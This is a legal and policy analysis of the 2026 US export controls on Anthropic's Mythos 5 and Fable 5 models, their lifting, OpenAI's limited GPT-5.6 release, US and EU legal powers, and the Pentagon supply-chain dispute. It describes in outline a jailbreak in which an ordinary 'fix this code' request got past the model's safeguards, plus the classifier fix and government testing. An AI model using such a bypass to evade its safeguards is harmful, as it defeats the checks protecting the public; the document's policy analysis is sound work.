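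Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not severe. But officials could reply that the examples matter less than the failure of the safeguards. If asking the model to "fix this code" got past them once, it might also give access to abilities that only Mythos has. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. This would explain why the administration was unmoved by the claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same work.

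Thezvi proposes an experiment that could settle whether the jailbreak gave attackers something new. Researchers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. People who don't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the Amazon technique and others using the weaker models. Greater success with Fable 5 would show that the jailbreak did add something. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but the tests it has described only repeat the tasks in the report.

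China's role is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not mention this when they discussed the jailbreak. According to thezvi, The Verge traced the suspicion to a brief incident some weeks earlier. If so, older worries about who had access to Mythos may have influenced the order as much as anything Amazon found.

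In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests AI models. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the decision because the rules did not require it.

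Reporters have seen the letters that imposed and lifted the controls, so the terms are well documented. The government's grounds are less clear because the Amazon report, the NSA's opinion of it and any evaluation by CAISI are not public. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the government knew of a danger that Anthropic's tests missed or whether it misjudged a routine finding.

### How the controls ended

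Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without an agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, then met Lutnick and other officials. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei stepped back from the talks, which reduced the friction.

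On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The permission extended to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so the government no longer required approved institutions to separate people by nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original controls, and overseas partners still had no access to Mythos 5.

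The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

The main technical change was the new classifier. Anthropic says the few attempts that get past it produce nothing detailed enough to help an attacker. The company's block rate of over 99% applies only to the Amazon technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would respond to a different jailbreak.

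Anthropic warned that the classifier's false alarms would send some routine programming tasks to Opus 4.8, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms. The programmer still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. Anthropic also said Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that caused the dispute.

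CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary is fair, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI praised the same safeguards that officials had treated as dangerously weak. However, strong safeguards can still contain one serious gap, and the praise reached the public through Anthropic.

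Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
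- It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this extends work Anthropic was already doing. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also recorded Anthropic's promises to cooperate on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He warned that the department could require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic could lose its foreign market if it breaks them.

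The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. It would probably score high on the last, because "fix this code" is an ordinary request. A common scale alone would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides would still have had to agree on how to weigh the scores.

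### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

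A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. No one had reported a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol, the largest of the three GPT‑5.6 models, as the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity and competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks.

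The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI said such arrangements should not become the long-term default because they keep the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It agreed to this one because it thought doing so was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks.

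CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June executive order on AI, which rules out mandatory licensing. A week earlier, however, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

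### How an order differs from a request

The order against Anthropic was legally binding, and the company faced prosecution if it ignored it, whereas the request to OpenAI carried no known penalty. Anthropic also had to withdraw a product that people were already using, which left the public without Fable 5 for about 19 days. OpenAI delayed a public release by 13 days and could keep testing the product with selected customers in the meantime.

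It is harder to say how free OpenAI was to refuse. It had just seen what happened when Anthropic did not comply quickly. One person familiar with the Anthropic order predicted to Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the process in the executive order. But Axios reports that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of an export control cannot fully explain its cooperation. A company may also cooperate to improve its relations with the government, or because it shares the concern.

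The request also had a lower threshold than the order. Officials justified the order by pointing to a specific flaw and, in their view, a failure to deal with it. GPT-5.6 had no publicly known flaw of this kind, and its capability was enough to prompt the request. A short delay may need less evidence than a sudden withdrawal, but a government that can obtain delays informally may also ask for them more often.

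The formal order left more of a record than the request to OpenAI. Lutnick signed dated letters that set out who needed a licence and when the requirement ended, and members of Congress could question Kessler about them. The letters were private, though, and the public learned their terms from Anthropic and the press. Under the request to OpenAI, a company left out of the preview could not easily tell whether OpenAI had failed to propose it or the government had objected, and each could say that the decision was the other's.

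## Did US law permit the order against Anthropic?

The Commerce Department has broad power to control exports, but it is doubtful that using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce withdrew the June order before any court ruled on it, so most of the legal analysis comes from outside lawyers, some of whom had supported Anthropic in its earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

### The letter and the powers behind it

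The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US statute on exports of dual-use goods and technology. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains that the act lets the Department of Commerce keep one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and uses that threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

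BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a stated activity. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for sales to particular customers in China that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick used the same tool against Anthropic, but his letter covered every foreign national, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

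Lutnick cited two provisions, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order was much broader and also covered Canadians and Britons. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

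The government's best reply is that users could pass on their access to the models. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes the letter as referring to "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," military intelligence. A user in a friendly country could share an account with a Chinese agency, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. But much the same is true of almost any online service. If the mere possibility of diversion were enough, the list of countries would hardly limit the government's power.

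The other provision, ECRA's 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That describes a frontier model better than a rule about military intelligence does. However, these controls apply to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Commerce might have had to show that it had identified models like Fable 5 in this way. It would still have had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

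### What counts as an export

The simplest kind of export is sending or taking an item, including software or technical data, out of the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. It is treated as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents do not count as foreign. Lutnick's letter covered both kinds of export, so it applied to a programmer in Toronto and to a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle.

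For the programmer in Seattle, the order's legality depends on what counts as a "release". A Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology. For example, a foreign engineer does not receive a machine's design by walking past it, but does by studying its blueprints. Someone using Fable 5 sends a request and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

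BIS's treatment of ordinary software also favours Anthropic. BIS has classified cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service outside the EAR. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the work is slow and difficult.

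The exclusion of object code matters because Commerce could argue that access to a model gradually reveals its technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review replies that if sharing object code is not a release merely because someone could reconstruct the source code, giving access to a model should not be a release merely because someone could distill it. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be more practical than reconstructing source code. But even if Commerce is right about distillation, its argument supports limiting bulk use better than it supports barring a Canadian programmer who asks a few questions a day.

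Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. If it didn't, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers, but few companies would test that interpretation when a mistake could lead to prosecution.

Anthropic might also have used an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated, a defence Harvard Law Review considers plausible. But this is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has arguably not disseminated it to them.

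### Weights, answers or access

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He finds its legal framework at least plausible on its face, although he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. He considers three things Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of it.

Model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put them on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Still, an "is informed" letter can cover an item that is not on the list. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the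 safeguards.

Commerce could instead have treated a model's dangerous answers as the export. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyber attacks. Working instructions for such an attack might therefore count as technology, whether a person or a model wrote them. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user receives the answer.

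A legal argument based on the models' answers does not match the order. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick required a licence for the two models by name, without mentioning their answers or saying which controlled items the answers would help someone develop. Most answers would also have nothing to do with weapons or cyber attacks. The dangerous ones did not yet exist on 12 June, so Commerce was at most restricting potential access to them.

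Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal argument would then depend on the same disputed facts as the rest of the affair, above all whether the Amazon technique gave attackers anything they could not get from weaker models.

Only the theory that access itself is an export would cover everything the order restricted. It is also the weakest theory, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the regulations address sending a file or a dataset, but fit awkwardly with a model replying in real time. He worries that a series of individual orders could settle the question before officials write a rule or the public comments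 on one.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would fill this gap by extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein infers from the vote that the House did not think existing law clearly covered such use. The vote is useful evidence of a gap but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has, and one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The bill also applies only to technology that is already controlled, so Commerce would still need a valid control on the model itself.

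### How a court might read the statute

Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges would decide for themselves what Congress meant by an export. They might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) expects courts to apply the doctrine to AI and concludes that no existing agency can broadly restrict the release of open weights or online access to models.

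Mark and Scher were considering a permanent approval system, which is much broader than an emergency order against two models. Commerce could also point out that Congress expressly gave it power over exports. But if serving a foreign customer is an export, Commerce could require licences for nearly every American AI service. A court would probably want clearer language from Congress before accepting that.

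The order would still be hard to challenge in court, because ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company must instead show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. FedEx made this kind of challenge over its liability for customers' shipments and lost, both in the 2020 decision and on appeal in 2022. A judge could therefore think that Commerce had the weaker reading of "release" and still refuse to strike the order down.

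Other statutes would not obviously have served the government better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions, covers a wide range of transactions, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred its use to control "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce can copy the Treasury's approach to cloud services, because they act under different statutes.

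### Legion's lawsuit

On 23 June 2026, Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction.

Legion argues that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion claims no current export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials.

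Because Legion is a customer, it has to show that the government caused its loss. Officials could reply that they barred only foreign nationals and that Anthropic chose to shut out everyone else. Legion can answer this more easily than a company with only American staff could, because the order directly covered its developers in Canada. Legion also says that Anthropic acted only under threat of enforcement.

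The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the order at issue is gone. They sometimes make an exception when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again. If the case ends without a decision on the merits, Commerce could send another company the same kind of letter with the question of access still undecided.

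### Is an AI model speech?

Even an order that Congress has authorised must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent also concerns export licences. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the US government treated it as an item that needed a licence. Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching, presenting or publishing his work. A federal trial court agreed in 1996 that the program was speech, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him.

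The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, sees the June order as a return to the same mistake. It argues that code conveys ideas and technical knowledge as well as making machines work, and that people need access to good software tools to express themselves. It also argues that export controls are unusually easy to abuse, especially when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

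*Bernstein* supports Anthropic less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned an academic who wanted other people to read his source code. The Ninth Circuit did not extend the same protection to object code. Mark and Scher think model weights resemble object code, because weights instruct a machine and nobody discusses them number by number. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. A control on weights would therefore raise the fewest First Amendment problems, but it would have affected almost none of Fable 5's users.

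The case for protecting a model's answers is stronger. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat a model as a speaker with rights. They think courts will probably protect what people write with its help, much as they protect other ways of spreading a person's message. The First Amendment also protects listeners, and the Supreme Court has recognised Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. An American who asks Fable 5 about politics could therefore claim protection as both a speaker and a listener. Someone who asks it to fix a program has a harder case, because the answer is partly a working tool.

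The order's text applied only to foreign nationals, and those abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights. But it also covered foreigners living in the United States, whom the Constitution does protect, and it led Anthropic to cut off Americans' access too. A court would find a much smaller burden on speech if it looked only at the order's text than if it considered the order's predictable effects.

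### When the government can require a licence

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government bans on expression before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The standard that emerged requires proof that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a trial court did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing what was supposedly the recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

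The evidence about Fable 5 would almost certainly fail this test. Anthropic says older models could reproduce the one exploit at issue, and the government has never published evidence that anyone was about to use the technique in an attack.

Courts are more willing to accept licensing. Mark and Scher, who favour government approval of dangerous models, argue that a licensing system can be lawful even if the First Amendment protects models. Where a licence restricts protected speech, the system normally needs four safeguards:

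- Clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- A prompt decision.
- Access to a court.
- A burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The June order does poorly against this list. Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain licences but, according to published accounts, did not give the criteria for granting them. Anthropic also had to withdraw its models before it could get a decision. The lack of ordinary court review under ECRA makes these problems worse. A system that targets only the "time, place and manner" of speech does not need these safeguards, but a worldwide ban on a group of users is hard to describe that way.

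Judges would also weigh the government's reasons. They apply strict scrutiny to restrictions that depend on the content of speech, so the government must show that the measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Other restrictions on speech get intermediate scrutiny and need only be substantially related to an important interest. A rule against answers about making pathogens would probably count as content-based, because officials would have to read the answers to enforce it. A rule about what software can do is more likely to get intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher cite cases in which courts let the government restrict the export of software that simulates nuclear reactions, and computer files for making untraceable guns.

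Preventing cyber and biological attacks would satisfy the first part of either test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support restrictions on models that might help people make biological weapons.

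Under strict scrutiny, the government would have more difficulty showing that the June order was narrowly tailored. The law in *Holder* banned help to named groups, whereas Lutnick's order cut off every foreigner, including British government testers and Anthropic's own staff. Commerce could have limited the order to Fable 5, required a fix by a deadline, or restricted users in the countries covered by the military-intelligence rule. The order would have a better chance if the judge saw Fable 5 mainly as a tool and applied intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least restrictive option.

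EFF disagrees with Mark and Scher less about the June order than their general positions suggest. EFF accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited rules, provided they are rational and even-handed. Mark and Scher defend a licensing system that Congress would create, with published standards and a way to challenge decisions in court. Their argument shows that Congress could probably require licences for dangerous models, but it offers little support for an unexplained letter issued under an older statute.

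### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

An otherwise lawful order can be unconstitutional if officials issue it to punish a company for speaking. Anthropic had already accused the Pentagon of doing this. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

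The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and said defence contractors could no longer do business with it. He made a formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic explains in a court brief that he used two statutes, which is why two courts have heard the dispute.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
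|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known step | Appeal of the March ruling reached the Ninth Circuit in April | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

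Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the test for retaliation. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

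Lin found unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the Pentagon's four-page justification cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It argued that the real problem was Anthropic's refusal to change the contract, and pointed out that talks had continued after the company spoke out. Lin thought the talks undermined the government's case, because officials who were still willing to buy Claude could hardly have feared that Anthropic would sabotage it.

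She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, because the government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping this step. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic across the government and the defence industry for its public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court held the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to block uses it considered necessary and authorised. The majority also found no constitutional violation, according to the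 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges disagreed mainly about what a supply chain risk is. The statute refers to someone who might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that an openly stated contract term could now make any supplier a security risk.

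The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California court rejected the wider punishment. Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the D.C. decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

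### Would a bad motive have invalidated the June order?

The order's timing gives some reason for suspicion. The Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in the week of 5 June (Miller 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), only days before the export order. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth then celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. EFF considers the order part of the same campaign against Anthropic.

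Still, the case that the order was retaliation is weaker than the retaliation case against the Pentagon. Hegseth did not issue the export order, and Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic changed its safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a release the same month, although it never sent OpenAI a binding order.

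The wording of the order matters too. In the Pentagon case, officials expressed anger at Anthropic's public statements in their justification, whereas the published parts of Lutnick's letter refer only to security. Judge Lin contrasted her case with one in which a presidential order had contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security. A court might well find the June order similar to that one and treat Hegseth's remarks as one official's opinion.

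If Anthropic persuaded a judge that its speech was a substantial motive, Commerce would have to show that it would have issued the same order to a company it liked. To do that, it would need the unpublished evaluation that Kessler mentioned to Congress, and it would have to explain why it sent a binding order to one company and a request to another. The D.C. Circuit's remark about "what" rather than "why" would not help Commerce, because the remark concerned Anthropic's motives, not the government's. The court's deference on national security might help a great deal, since a judge who accepts the government's assessment of the danger has less reason to look for another motive.

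## What powers do the EU, US states and other governments have?

The European Union has the clearest power to take a model away from the public. Its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer for refusing. The US federal government had to rely on export law for its June order. California and New York mainly make developers disclose their precautions, and Britain has no law written for restricting models. China can suspend an AI service quickly, but its rules are mostly about content.

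### Which models face the strictest EU rules

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national regulators handle most of the rest of the Act, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. A model that helped people make biological weapons would easily fit this definition.

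Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as equivalent, using criteria such as its capabilities, number of users and the tools it can operate. Neither route requires evidence that anyone has misused the model.

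*Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the capability test, or once it knows that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must justify the claim. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

*Article 55* then imposes four duties on the developer:

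- Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the machines it runs on from intruders.

Under EU law, the developer's duty to reduce risks from the model's use covers misuse by third parties. Publishing the weights does not remove this duty. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk, as the amended text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows.

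### From a warning to a recall

A case can start with an alert from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise on AI risks. Under Article 90, the panel can alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It has to give facts and reasons but doesn't have to prove the danger. The Commission can also act without an alert.

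The AI Office can next request documents or evaluate the model. Article 92 allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is obeying the Act if its documents aren't enough to tell. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need to find beforehand that the model is dangerous.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand the model's weights and the same access for evaluators that the developer's own employees have. This access matters for misuse because testers who can use only the public version may measure how strong the safeguards are without learning what the model could do if someone got past them. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do.

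Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. That standard is higher than suspicion but lower than proof that an attack is likely. The Act doesn't specify how much uplift meets the standard, or whether evaluators must compare the model with other tools.

Oddly, Article 93 sets no separate test for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission may request these measures where "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this could allow a recall without the evaluation that a milder fix requires. A court would probably resist that reading, because EU law generally requires stronger reasons for heavier burdens. Article 93 also lets the Commission request compliance with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, but it omits Article 55, which contains the duty to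 reduce systemic risks. The Commission would therefore normally need an evaluation before asking for better safeguards, unless it treated the weak safeguards as an infringement and began proceedings for a fine.

The Commission can negotiate with a developer before it requests anything. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. If the developer then broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen proceedings. By contrast, Anthropic's commitments to the US government in June were formally voluntary.

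### Hearings, fines and urgent orders

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, they must give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. In that case, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

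The Commission cannot itself switch off a hosted model, so it relies on fines. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the limit would be €1.2 billion. Before fining a developer, the Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld information or access, or ignored a requested measure. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can ask to see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may see the confidential parts.

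The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul a binding restriction, under the general rules for challenging EU decisions. Suing doesn't suspend the restriction, so the developer would have to ask for a suspension separately and show that waiting for the ruling would cause it serious harm.

The implementing regulation also provides a much faster procedure, which lets the Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures explicitly include keeping a model off the market. As well as the risk, the Commission must find an infringement, but only a prima facie one, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

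This power may be open to challenge. The Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim orders, and Article 101 requires the Commission only to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining developers. A company could argue that only the EU's legislators could give the Commission a power this strong. The Commission could reply that a procedure for serious risks would be of little use if it couldn't prevent damage while officials investigated.

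### When the EU powers began, and how the Commission has used them

Developers have had to follow the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted on 8 July, kept that date. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

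In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

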